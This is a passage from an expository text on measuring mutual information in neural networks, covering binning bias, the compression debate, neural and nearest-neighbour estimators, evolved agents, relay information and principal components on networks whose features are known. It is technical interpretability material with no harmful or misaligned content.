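Counting instead underestimates I(X;M), the information about the input itself. In a deterministic network with discrete activations, I(X;M) equals the entropy of M, and the entropy estimated from N samples cannot exceed log₂ N. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, drew 1,000 samples of up to 20 independent bits. Their estimates fell below the true entropy from about seven bits and levelled off near log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. By their criterion, 800 samples are enough for a layer of seven binary units and 10,000 for a layer of ten. A layer of eight units with 8-bit activations, which other researchers had already tried to measure, would need about 10³⁵ samples.

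### The dispute over compression

In the best-known use of binning, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked a network's layers during training on the "information plane", whose axes are the information a layer holds about the input and the information it holds about the correct label. Their network had up to seven small layers and used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an activation function that maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. Both quantities rose early in training, then the information about the input fell for most of the remaining time. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this fall compression, attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

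The counts covered all 4,096 possible inputs, so they had no sampling bias, and the resulting mutual information values are exact for the binned layer. But the information in the unbinned layer stays at 12 bits unless two inputs share a hidden state (see the previous section).

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same fall. When they replaced tanh with rectified linear units, the fall disappeared. They found the same difference between tanh and rectified linear units in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a different estimator.

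A single unit shows how binning can create apparent compression. Its input X is Gaussian, and its activation tanh(wX) is sorted into 30 bins. As the weight w grows from a small value, the activations spread over more bins and the binned information rises. When w is very large, almost every input drives the activation close to −1 or 1, so nearly all activations fall into the two outermost bins and the binned information drops to about 1 bit. The true information does not change, because the function is one-to-one for every nonzero w. With a rectified linear unit, the negative half of the inputs lands in the bin for zero, while the positive half spreads over more bins of a given width as w grows. Tanh networks that start with small weights usually have to saturate their units to learn anything useful, so their binned estimates tend to show compression.

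Two other parts of the original account also failed. Saxe and colleagues found comparable compression when they trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the randomness from the updates, and they found networks that generalised well without compressing. They did confirm something close to the original intuition, because when only some of the inputs mattered for the task, information about the irrelevant ones fell during training, even though total information about the input could rise. This happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

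*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) found that binned estimates for ordinary networks measure how clustered the hidden states are. It also studied networks with noise in their hidden layers, where a fall in I(X;M) is a real loss of information, and tied compression in these networks to the same clustering. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that scattered hidden states occupy many cells with a small probability each, while clustered ones occupy a few cells with a large probability each, so clustering lowers the binned estimate. If 4,096 equally likely hidden states move from separate cells into two equally full ones, the estimate drops from 12 bits to 1, although the next layer can still tell all the states apart.

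*Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fits the estimator to the activations instead of fixing it in advance. Schwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), cites it for finding compression in networks whose activation functions do not saturate. This weakens the idea that saturation alone produces compression. But it doesn't show that the network discards information, because an adaptive estimator still needs a resolution, which the network itself does not have.

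Nothnagel and Geiger avoided having to choose a resolution by training 375 networks with binary hidden units, so the later layers receive only binary codes. In a large majority of the experiments, the information about the input ended at least 25% below its maximum. One MNIST network finished with slightly more than log₂ 10 bits, which suggests that most images had collapsed onto ten codes, one per digit. But in the cases they plotted, the information was highest in the first epoch, so those networks did not show the initial rise described in the 2017 account.

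Compression was also not reliably associated with higher accuracy. The rank correlation between the information remaining at the end of training and accuracy on held-out data was −0.76 for one architecture on MNIST and +0.86 for another on FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Networks that kept less information therefore tended to be more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. One likely reason is that a layer can lose information about the input by discarding either irrelevant detail or information about the class.

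The dispute about the original claims is now largely over. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) presents the 2017 curves as a result for one kind of network and one estimator. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) lists the difficulty of estimation and the doubtful link to generalisation among the theory's weaknesses. Compression occurs in networks with discrete activations, but it has been measured reliably only up to about ten binary units. More elaborate estimators also have limits. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions an estimator for image-recognition networks that, according to its developers, did not scale to the widths of the standard architectures VGG and ResNet.

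Treating activations as equal when they differ by less than some tolerance can cause the same trouble as choosing a bin width. In a small research sprint, a team tried to measure whether two networks work in the same way. They divided the mutual information between a layer of one network and a layer of the other by the joint entropy of the two layers, which gives 1 if each layer determines the other. They trained 20 networks to return the first of five input bits and 20 to return an arbitrary but fixed bit for each five-bit input. They counted activations as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001 per unit on average. The team expected the networks with the arbitrary rule to resemble one another more, but the plots were too messy to show whether they did.

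Team members later wrote that they had tested a proxy for their theory with a proxy for its prediction, set numerical thresholds almost at random, and not worked out beforehand what each outcome would mean. A more basic flaw in the measure is that any two layers that keep all 32 possible inputs distinct share 5 bits and get a perfect score, whatever the networks compute.

### Nearest neighbours

The estimator that Kraskov and colleagues published in 2004 uses distances between samples instead of bins. The distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in E and their distance in M. For each sample, the estimator finds the distance d to its k-th nearest neighbour. It then counts how many samples lie within d when only E matters, n_E, and how many when only M matters, n_M. The estimate is

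I(E;M) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_E + 1) + ψ(n_M + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. Roughly, the formula averages ln[kN/(n_E n_M)] over the samples.

With 1,000 samples and k = 3, if E and M are unrelated, about 55 samples will be close in E and about 55 in M, about three of which are close in both by chance. The ratio is 3,000/55², or about 1, so the estimate, which is its logarithm, is about zero. If E and M are strongly related, the samples that are close in one are mostly close in the other, and both counts might be only 10. The ratio is then 3,000/10² = 30, and the estimate is ln 30 = 3.4 nats, or 4.9 bits.

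The method uses small distances where samples are dense and larger ones where they are sparse. But like k-means, it depends on the scale of each unit, so rescaling a single unit can change the estimate.

High dimensions are a worse problem. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that if the finest relevant detail is a tenth of each variable's range, an estimator that has to resolve it everywhere needs far more than 10 samples in one dimension, 100 in two and 10 billion in ten. In practice, they write, traditional methods often break down beyond about ten dimensions, counting E and M together, while a layer of a language model has thousands.

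### Neural lower bounds

Neural estimators train a second network, called a critic, to distinguish real pairs of E and M from shuffled ones, in which the hidden state comes from a different input. The critic gives each pair a score T. In bits, the estimator called MINE uses the inequality

I(E;M) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − log₂(average of 2ᵀ over shuffled pairs),

which holds for every possible critic. Training searches for the critic that makes the right-hand side as large as possible.

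For the binary unit from the first section, which matched the block's drift 80% of the time, matching pairs make up 80% of the real pairs and 50% of the shuffled ones, a ratio of 1.6. For mismatching pairs the ratio is 0.4. The best critic scores each pair with the logarithm of its ratio, 0.68 or −1.32. The first average is 0.28 and the second term is zero, so the bound equals the true mutual information, 0.28 bits. Halving these scores lowers the bound to 0.22 bits, and giving every pair the same score lowers it to zero.

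InfoNCE, the other widely used neural estimator, trains a critic to identify which hidden state in a batch of K real pairs belongs to a given value of E. The estimate is log₂ K plus the average log₂ of the probability that the critic assigns to the correct hidden state. This average is at most zero, so the estimate cannot exceed log₂ K, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128 pairs.

Both inequalities hold for exact averages, so an estimate from a finite sample may not be a bound. Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked neural estimates during training on limited data. On the training pairs, the estimate rose past the true value as the critic fitted finer detail, with no visible change in the curve at that point. On held-out pairs, the estimate rose and then collapsed. They recommend stopping when the held-out estimate peaks and reporting the training estimate at that point.

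### Tests against known answers

Researchers can test an estimator on a distribution whose mutual information they know. They start, for example, with jointly Gaussian variables, for which the previous section gave a formula, and pass each side through an invertible function. This makes the data harder to analyse but leaves the mutual information unchanged. Czyż and colleagues published a suite of 40 such tasks in 2023, with up to 50 dimensions on each side.

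Abdelaleem and colleagues ran InfoNCE on this suite. For Gaussian variables with 50 dimensions on each side, the plain version estimated 1.40 nats instead of the true 1.62. For a 25-dimensional task twisted into spirals, it estimated 0.70 instead of 1.02. Their own procedure divides the data into more and more subsets, repeats the estimate on each and extrapolates to an infinite sample. This raised the estimates to 1.60 and 0.97, the second with an uncertainty of 0.24. They recommend reporting a failure if the estimates from the subsets do not follow a straight line. Repeating an estimate on smaller subsets can also expose the counting bias. In the example with ten classes and 1,024 codes, halving the 60,000 inputs raises the bias from 0.11 to 0.22 bits.

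Estimates of large values face a more fundamental limit. McAllester and Stratos proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can use N samples to guarantee a lower bound that grows faster than log N. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that makes this plausible. X is a number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and Y is whichever of n equal intervals X falls in. Their mutual information is log n, but N samples can land in at most N intervals, so they can't show how many others there are. A mutual information of 40 bits would require about a trillion intervals.

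*InfoBridge* (2025) tested estimators on true mutual information values of 10, 20, 40 and 80 with 100,000 training samples, and MINE and InfoNCE failed to capture the high values. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) reports that other neural methods fail early on discrete data as the numbers of dimensions and categories grow. Both papers promote competing estimators, but the theorem gives an independent reason to expect trouble at high values. This limit matters most for I(X;M). It is harmless for a world variable with ten values, because mutual information with such a variable is at most 3.32 bits.

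Foresti and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour, critic-based and generative estimators and found that none was best overall. In low dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the critics and needed much less computation. In one test, the researchers paired photographs of the same class and represented each by 16 numbers from a trained network. Kraskov's estimator was never off by more than 0.01 nats, while another nearest-neighbour estimator had an error as large as the true value every time. On pairs of raw MNIST images, with 784 pixels each, neither finished in the time allowed. MINE finished, but its error was 0.40 nats on a true value of 2.3 nats when the images shared a digit, and 2.30 nats on a true value of 5 nats when they shared a brightness level.

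Generative estimators, which model the data itself, were more accurate when the mutual information was large. One of them, MINDE, estimated about 100 nats between two sets of 64 Gaussian variables, where the true value was 128. When Foresti and colleagues converted each variable to a uniform one, an invertible change that leaves the true value the same, MINDE's estimate fell to 50.

The test most relevant to hidden layers may be one in which Abdelaleem and colleagues varied how many underlying variables carried the shared information. They used two 500-dimensional vectors that shared 4 bits. When ten underlying variables carried those bits, 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate. With 100, InfoNCE recovered only part of the information even from about 100,000 samples, and with 500 its estimate stayed far below the true value. A low estimate for a wide layer can therefore mean either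 that the layer holds little information about E or that many directions each hold a little.

### PCA before estimation

Most estimators work best in few dimensions, so researchers often reduce the activations to a few principal components first. By the data-processing inequality, this step can lose information about E but cannot add any. In the previous section's layer (5A, 0.5B), the first component contains only A. Even a perfect estimator with unlimited data would therefore give an estimate of zero for B from that component, although the full layer encodes B.

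Compression can still be worthwhile. In tests by Foresti and colleagues, critic-based estimators failed completely on uncompressed colour photographs but were nearly perfect on short codes from a trained network. They add that the codes must contain the relevant information. A network trained on the images can learn which features matter, whereas PCA keeps whatever varies most. Abdelaleem and colleagues similarly object that methods that compress the two variables separately can miss the signal they share.

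Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Through Generation*, used PCA in this way on language models. They wanted to know whether a model's hidden states hold more information about the right answer when the model generates the answer as text than when a classifier reads it from a single pooled vector. A text of n tokens gives n hidden states. Before applying MINE, they used PCA to replace these n vectors with a few weighted combinations of them, without reducing the number of hidden units. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the estimate rose from 0.593 with one component to 0.661 with ten and then levelled off.

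Kowsher and colleagues take the plateau to mean that further components add little. They may be right, but the mutual information can rise again after a plateau as more components are included. Suppose a third unit joins the example layer, giving (5A, 2D, 0.5B), where D is independent of A and B and also takes the values +1 and −1. If the target is A and B together, the first component gives 1 bit, the first two still give 1 bit, and all three give 2 bits. The estimate can also plateau because the remaining information is spread over more directions than the critic can learn from the available data.

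For their main comparison, Kowsher and colleagues reduced the generating models' hidden states to two principal components but gave MINE the classifying model's pooled vector without reducing it. The estimated mutual information was higher for generation, and they present this as support for a theorem that a pooled vector cannot hold more information than the hidden states it summarises. But the theorem compares a pooled vector with the complete hidden states of the same model, so it does not establish whether two principal components from a separately trained model hold more or less information than the pooled vector.

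## Mutual information with the world in small agents and classifiers

The falling-block agent's mutual information with its world can be calculated exactly, because its network is deterministic and there are only 80 possible trials. Running them all gives the probability of each combination of world state, sensor reading and hidden state. Marstaller and colleagues used this game to test whether agents that play it better also represent more of their surroundings.

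### The falling-block experiment

Their measure R, the conditional information I(E;M|S), can also be written as

R = I(E;M) − I(E;M;S),

where I(E;M;S) is the information that world, hidden state and sensors all share. M covers the two output units as well as the ten hidden ones. They condition on the sensor state S to exclude mere copies, like the digital camera's.

The world variable E combines the four yes-or-no variables from the first section (sensor activity and the block's side, size and drift). Marstaller and colleagues compute R for all four together and for each bit alone. The sensor state already determines the bit for sensor activity, so that bit adds nothing to R, and R can be at most 3 bits.

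Conditioning on the current reading only prevents a copy of that reading from raising R. A camera that also kept the previous frame would have a positive R in this world, because two successive frames can reveal the drift. Memory can therefore raise R even when the agent never uses that memory.

Either a neural network or a Markov Brain controlled each agent. Both kinds of network had four sensor units, ten hidden units and two output units. Units in the neural networks pass weighted sums through a tanh function, and evolution sets the connections as well as the weights. Markov Brains have binary units, which logic gates with up to four inputs and four outputs update. A genetic algorithm evolved populations of 100 agents. Each agent played all 80 trials, and every correct decision multiplied its score by 1.1, while every wrong one divided it by 1.1. Agents with higher scores left more offspring,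 with random mutations. Marstaller and colleagues ran the algorithm 200 times for each kind of network, with 10,000 generations per run.

Markov Brains evolved perfect play in 18 of 200 runs, while the best neural network got 77 of the 80 decisions right. Average fitness and average R rose over the generations in both kinds of agent, and R ended higher in the Markov Brains. Any two quantities that rise over time will correlate, whatever the reason, so a comparison among the 200 final agents of each kind is more informative. Among these, the rank correlation (Spearman's) between fitness and R was 0.55 for Markov Brains and −0.10 for neural networks, the latter not significant (P = 0.15). Marstaller and colleagues conclude that R increases with fitness in both systems. That holds for the trend over generations, but among the final agents only for the Markov Brains.

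Other measurements support the idea that Markov Brains came to rely on memory. As these brains evolved, the information that a sensor reading gives about the next action first rose and then fell, so their actions depended more and more on internal states. In the neural networks, this information rose slightly overall.

Given the current sensor reading, both kinds of network also carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the present. Marstaller and colleagues attribute this to the time needed to judge a block's direction, which takes at least two readings. But the comparison favours the past because a plain copy of an old reading counts towards R, and the bit for sensor activity, which adds nothing to R for the present, can add to it for an earlier step.

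### Why R did not follow fitness in the neural networks

Marstaller and colleagues speculate that tanh units have trouble storing information about the world, whereas logic gates can compute any function of their inputs. There are at least two other explanations, one of which concerns the measurement.

To compute R for the neural networks, they reduced every hidden activation to one bit, 0 if it was negative and 1 otherwise. They state that this introduces no bias. Their argument starts from the fact that sorting a continuous variable into narrow bins of width Δ gives an entropy of about h − log₂ Δ, where h is its differential entropy. R can be written as

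R = H(E,S) + H(M,S) − H(S) − H(E,M,S),

and M appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the log₂ Δ terms cancel. The cancellation is exact only as Δ shrinks to zero, as they acknowledge. Their bins each cover half of a unit's range.

If a hidden unit has an activation of 0.2 when the block moves left and 0.8 when it moves right, binarizing turns both values into 1. The measured R is then zero, though the true value could be a full bit. By the data-processing inequality, binarizing can lower R but cannot raise it. Markov Brains lose no information this way because their units are already binary. Binarizing may therefore partly explain why the neural networks have a lower measured R and why it doesn't track their fitness.

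Finer bins would create a different problem. An agent passes through at most 1,600 hidden states, so fine enough bins would put each state in its own cell. If the network maps different sensor histories to different states, R would then equal all the information those histories contain about the world beyond what the current reading provides, however badly the agent played.

A better solution is to make the network itself use bits, as in the networks with coarse activations in the second section. In *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) evolved recurrent networks that round every memory value to 0 or 1 before using it in the next step.

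The remaining explanation is that neural networks may carry the information from the start, and evolution changes only whether they use it. In an earlier trial with fixed layers, Marstaller and colleagues had seen R stay roughly constant while fitness rose. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, again found that R changed little as recurrent networks evolved. They suggest that the design of these networks preserves information automatically, so the networks only have to evolve a way to use it. If so, the correlation of −0.10 shows that the amount of information carried did not limit performance, not that the networks failed to represent the world.

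### When conditioning adds information

Conditioning on S can increase the mutual information between E and M, as in the first section's example of a remembered column, as well as reduce it, as in the camera argument. The simplest example of an increase is M = E XOR S, where E and S are independent fair bits and M is 1 when they differ. M alone gives no information about E, so I(E;M) = 0, but M and S together determine E, so R = 1 bit and the three-way term I(E;M;S) is −1 bit.

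According to Hintze and colleagues, the three-way term is usually negative, so R is usually larger than I(E;M). In those cases, conditioning on the sensors adds more information from synergy than it removes from copying.

Crediting the agent with this information is defensible because the agent has both its sensors and its hidden state and could combine them, though it may not do so. In this example, no single threshold on a weighted sum of M and S recovers E, so a neural network would need another layer to use the bit that R measures. Reporting both R and I(E;M) at least shows how much of the information depends on combining M and S.

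### Which units hold the information

R is calculated for the network as a whole. Hintze and colleagues studied how information is spread over units by evolving agents for a similar game with 64 starting conditions. They ran 400 populations each of Markov Brains, simple recurrent networks and LSTMs (recurrent networks with a more elaborate memory mechanism), and analysed the agents that reached perfect play. For each agent, they built a table with a row for each of three concepts (the block's size, location and direction) and a column for each of the ten hidden units. Each cell holds the information one unit has about one concept, given the sensors.

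They then measured smearedness, the degree to which single units hold information about several concepts. For each pair of concepts, the overlap in a unit is the smaller of its two information values, and the score adds up these overlaps across all pairs and units. A unit with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size has overlaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, so it adds 0.7 to the total. A unit with information about only one concept adds nothing. A second score applies the same rule to pairs of units, to measure how much different units hold information about the same concept. Both scores were lowest in Markov Brains and highest in simple recurrent networks.

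Hintze and colleagues also replaced sensor readings with random ones at various rates. Markov Brains were the most robust to this noise and simple recurrent networks the least, and they conclude that smeared representations make a network vulnerable to noise. The evidence for this is thin, because the regression line is fitted to only three points, the averages for the three kinds of network, and these networks differ in many ways besides smearedness.

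The scores also miss information that no single unit holds, and Bohm and colleagues found that evolved Markov Brains can store information this way. The Brains received one bit per step and had to output the bits from one, three, five, seven and eight steps earlier. In 100 of 250 runs, they learned to do this perfectly. For each output, Bohm and colleagues searched all 255 combinations of the eight memory units for the smallest set that determined the correct answer. The size of this set is the information's fragmentation.

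In one perfect brain, an output depended on two memory units that each carried zero bits about it. The brain stored x XOR y in one unit and y in the other, where x was an input bit and y was the next input bit. One step later it combined the two units, and because (x XOR y) XOR y = x, this recovered the original bit with the right delay. Bohm and colleagues compare this to encryption with a one-time pad, in which neither the key nor the coded message reveals anything alone. A table of single units would show zero for both, so the smearedness scores may make Markov Brains look less smeared than they are.

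Sometimes the information is not in memory at all. Bohm and colleagues also evolved agents for a harder block-catching game, in which the decision depended on both the block's size and its direction. Even in the last quarter of a block's fall, the memories of perfect players lacked full information about many of its properties. The agent with the simplest of these brains had already positioned itself correctly by then, and its memory reliably held only the direction in which to move.

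Bohm and colleagues suggest that such agents either forget the evidence after deciding or move so that their sensors supply what they would otherwise have to remember. R excludes whatever the sensors supply, so an agent can play perfectly and still have a low R.

### Relay information and knockouts

R cannot measure what a classifier has learned if the classifier receives its whole input at once. The hidden layer is then a function of the input, as in the camera, so R is always zero. *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (Hintze and Adami, 2023) therefore replaces R with a measure of the information that passes through a given set of units on its way to the output.

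They trained a network with 20 hidden tanh units on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Call the true digit D and the network's answer Y, and divide the hidden units into a candidate set M_R and the remaining units M_0. The relay information is

I_R = I(D; Y; M_R | M_0),

the information that the digit, the answer and the candidate set share when the state of the remaining units is known. If the hidden units together determine the answer, this simplifies to I(D;Y|M_0). In words, I_R is how much the answer still reveals about the digit to someone who already knows all the units outside the set. Hintze and Adami condition on M_0 so that an idle unit that merely copies a working one gets no credit.

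Twenty units have over a million possible subsets, so Hintze and Adami use a greedy search:

1. Put all 20 units in the candidate set.
2. Try moving each unit out in turn and compute the relay information of the units left in the set.
3. Permanently move out the unit whose departure costs the least.
4. Repeat until one unit is left.

This takes 210 calculations and about 30 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with about 24 hours for testing every subset. Removing two units always loses at least as much information as removing either one alone, so removing a pair first can never lose less than removing the best single unit. The search can still remove the wrong unit at a later step if units are redundant. In practice, fewer than 0.9% of the subsets carried more information than the ones it selected.

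To test the method on units with known roles, Hintze and Adami built a second network from ten small ones. Each small network had two hidden units and learned to distinguish one digit from the other nine. They joined the ten without further training, so they knew which pair of units served which digit. Apart from some noise, the method identified the right pairs. In the ordinary network, however, information about each digit was spread over many units, and removing a single unit often had little or no effect on performance.

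Hintze and Adami then disabled sets of units by setting their activations to zero. A regression on relay information and the number of units in the set explained at least 75% of the variance in the knockout effect in the composite network, and at least 45% in the ordinary one, where the share varied by digit. They attribute these percentages to relay information, which was the stronger predictor. Set size may account for part of the explained variance, however, because larger sets tend both to carry more information and to do more damage when disabled.

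Hintze and Adami mention earlier work in which information and knockouts disagreed, and give redundancy as one reason. In the second section's example of redundancy, two units both equal A, which is +1 or −1. If the network outputs the sign of their sum, disabling either unit alone doesn't change the output, but disabling both makes it useless. Relay information is correctly zero for each unit and 1 bit for the pair.

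Now suppose the output depends only on unit 1, and unit 2 is an idle copy. Disabling unit 1 ruins the output, while disabling unit 2 has no effect. But relay information is again zero for each unit, because either one alone reveals the answer. Conditioning was meant to discount the idle copy, but it also discounts unit 1. The activations and outputs are the same as in the previous network, so no measure that uses only these can distinguish the two networks.

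Bohm and colleagues found this ambiguity in the brain of a block-catching agent, where two different sets of units each perfectly predicted the next state of a memory unit. They could sometimes settle such cases by checking which connections existed, but here the connections allowed both sets.

Knockouts can also make an uninformative unit look informative. A unit stuck at 1 for every image carries no information, but it adds a constant to the sums that later units compute. Setting it to zero shifts those sums and may change the network's answers. Replacing its activation with its average, as in the first section's knockout, would leave the network unchanged.

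Biologists face the redundancy problem when they disable genes. *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?* (Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues, 2008) compared single knockouts with a multiple-knockout analysis based on the Shapley value, which averages a component's contribution over all combinations of the others. For a hidden layer, the number of combinations again doubles with each added unit.

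Hintze and Adami also applied information theory, clustering and principal component analysis to the same hidden states. After reducing each unit to one bit, they found that the layer of 20 units had an entropy of only 3.32 bits, almost exactly log₂ 10. K-means on the original activations worked best with about ten clusters, and the first two principal components showed the images grouped by digit. The tools agree here because training had grouped the hidden states roughly by digit, so the dense regions of activation space and the main directions of variation both correspond to the labels.

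### Redundancy and synergy in hidden layers

Partial information decomposition, which the second section introduced, splits the information that a layer has about the label into "atoms". One atom, for example, is the information available either from unit 3 alone or from units 1 and 2 together. Ehrlich and colleagues assign each atom a degree of synergy, m, the smallest number of units that supplies it. In this example m is 1, because unit 3 is enough. The average number of units needed, which the second section mentioned, is the average of m over all atoms, weighted by their information. Ehrlich and colleagues call it representational complexity:

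C = Σ (information in atom × m) / I(label; layer).

If four labels each have their own unit, which switches on only for that label, C is 1. If four binary units encode 16 labels as binary numbers, C is 1.67. Identifying the label then takes all four units, but each unit alone rules out half the labels.

To calculate C exactly, Ehrlich and colleagues trained digit classifiers with three layers of five units, each unit restricted to eight activation levels. Over 20 training runs, the networks averaged 95.1% accuracy on new images. These networks showed the fall in C during training and from layer to layer mentioned earlier. Their output had one unit per digit and a C of 1. When Ehrlich and colleagues used a binary code for the output instead, C in the hidden layers fell below that of the output code, which suggests that the hidden layers were not simply approaching the output's format.

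C can be low even when units duplicate each other's roles. If every unit in a layer carries the same bit, C is 1, yet disabling any one unit would not lose the bit. Ehrlich and colleagues also propose measuring this redundancy as the average number of alternative ways in which each piece of information is available.

Five units is about the practical limit for the full decomposition. In wider layers, analysing a random sample of five units misses information that requires more than five, and it can make information seem to require several units when one unit outside the sample has it alone. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer to combine units into groups of d and treat each group as a single variable. The true C then lies between the grouped value and d times that value. This range spans a factor of two for ten units in pairs, but a factor of 200 for 1,000 units in five groups, which barely constrains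 C.

### Choosing the world variable

Everything so far depends on an investigator's choice of E, and two studies tried to choose it in a more principled way. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) compared hidden states with ideal beliefs. An ideal belief is the probability distribution over states of the world that follows from everything the agent has observed and done, given the rules of the environment. The choice has a theoretical basis, because an agent that knows this distribution needs nothing else from its history to act optimally.

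In one task, an agent walks down a 50-step corridor and must turn the correct way at the end to find a treasure. Only its first observation shows which way to turn. Lambrechts and colleagues trained five types of recurrent network to predict the future reward of each action, and used MINE to estimate the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs. The task has 102 states in which a trial can continue, so the information cannot exceed log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The linear correlation between information and reward was 0.82 in this task and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four others.

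Remembering which way to turn takes only 1 of the 5 bits. Most of the rest concerns the agent's position in the corridor, which the network needs for accurate predictions because a reward counts for 2% less with each step of delay. Lambrechts and colleagues note that predicting rewards generally takes more information than acting well.

The correlation may also be partly an artifact of how the measurements were made. They come from trials that each agent generates itself, and an agent that stays near the start visits few states, so its hidden state has little to be informative about. Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurements with partly and fully random actions, and the information still rose during training, which suggests that the artifact is not the whole explanation.

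They also added variables that wandered at random and did not affect the reward. Information about these variables fell during training, while information about the relevant part of the belief rose. With four such variables in the corridor task, the network they plotted still carried more information about the irrelevant variables than about the relevant ones, because the irrelevant ones had more entropy. The direction of change during training was therefore a better guide to which variables mattered than the amount of information.

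Particle physicists already have variables they find useful. Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, trained a network with 11 hidden layers to recognise simulated collisions that produce "stops", hypothetical partners of the top quark. Physicists had designed a variable, m_T2, for this purpose. To compute it, they consider every way two invisible particles could share the momentum missing from a collision, and take the smallest result.

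Roxlo and Reece divided the mutual information between a hidden unit and m_T2 by the square root of the product of their entropies, which gives 1 if each determines the other. The most influential units in layers 2, 3 and 5 scored 0.31, 0.31 and 0.20. The entropy of a continuous variable grows without limit as its bins become finer, so the scores depend on the bins and are meaningful mainly in comparison with one another.

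The unit in layer 2 was also active only when m_T2 exceeded the mass of the W boson, the point above which m_T2 becomes useful. Roxlo and Reece generated artificial inputs that strongly activated the unit. These had a large missing momentum and two energetic leptons (here electrons or muons) pointing away from it. A weighted sum of five input variables imitated the unit fairly well, without the search over ways of dividing the missing momentum that m_T2 requires. The unit was related to m_T2, as the mutual information indicated, but its calculation was much simpler.

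### Larger networks

Most of these methods quickly become impractical as networks grow. The size of the search for fragmented information doubles with each added unit, and the full partial information decomposition is limited to five units. Hintze and Adami conjecture that their greedy search could analyse 1,000 units in a day, but this estimate covers only computing time. A thousand binary units have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible codes, and 60,000 images can give reliable frequencies only if training has confined the layer to very few of those codes, as it did in the network with 20 units.

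More recent work has studied larger networks by replacing exact counts with estimates. After applying PCA, Kowsher and colleagues (2025) used a neural estimator, and Rajpal and Goodman (2026) used a Gaussian formula. In Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), exact counts were still limited to about ten binary units per layer.

Applying R to a language model raises another problem, which unlimited data and computing power would not solve. If S is the whole prompt, the hidden state is a function of S, so R is zero for every world variable, as it is for the camera. If S is only the latest token, R includes whatever information about E the model retains from the earlier text. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last hidden state almost always determines the entire prompt, so R would then equal all the information the prompt provides about E beyond what its last token provides, both before and after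 training.

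## Principal components of networks whose features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features computed by a network trained on photographs or ordinary text, so nobody can tell which features a plot of its principal components leaves out. Some researchers have therefore designed tasks in which they choose every feature the network must compute. They train the network until it computes them all, then check which ones its principal components show.

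### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on lists of random bits. They trained one output to match a single bit (the easy feature) and a second to indicate whether the sum of four other bits was odd (the hard feature). The remaining bits were noise. The two features were independent, and each was 1 half the time. In the main experiments, the input contained four copies of the easy bit so that both features involved four inputs, but a single copy gave similar results.

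The networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. They ended with perfect accuracy on both, even for inputs outside the training set. Both features then had the same role, since each determined one of the two outputs.

To measure how strongly the last hidden layer represents a feature, Lampinen and colleagues run a probe in reverse, using linear regression to predict the hidden state from the feature. For a feature with two values, the best prediction is the mean hidden state of all inputs with the same value. The variance explained by the feature is

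R² = 1 − (mean squared distance between hidden states and predictions) / (total variance).

The regression is fit on one set of inputs, and R² is computed on another. If a feature's two values are equally common and their mean hidden states are a distance d apart, R² is d²/4 divided by the total variance. In the layer (5A, 0.5B) from the second section, the means are 10 apart for A and 1 apart for B, so R² is 99.0% for A and 1.0% for B, the same percentages PCA gave.

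*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed the same experiments, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the trained networks and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that separated the inputs by the easy feature alone, so anyone who saw only this plot would think that the network computed a single bit.

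Lampinen and colleagues then removed all but the leading components from the hidden states and looked at the outputs. With two components left, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance and stayed there until at least four components remained. When they instead removed the leading components and kept the rest, accuracy on the easy feature fell first.

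In another set of plots, the hard feature already separated along the third component. A person may be able to see a separation that is still not enough for the output unit, because training fitted that unit's weights to all the components together. Each additional easy feature pushed the hard one back by one component, so with four easy features it appeared only on the sixth. Lampinen and colleagues think that if a realistic network computes hundreds or thousands of features, the easy ones would probably obscure some complex but important ones in any typical plot.

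### Shifting the hidden state

These results would matter less if the output layer ignored the directions the regression found, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it used them. For each feature, they took the difference between its two predicted hidden states and added multiples of it to the hidden state of every test input. Shifts along the easy feature's direction could flip the easy label for every input without changing any hard label. Shifts along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard labels, and only extremely large shifts affected the easy ones.

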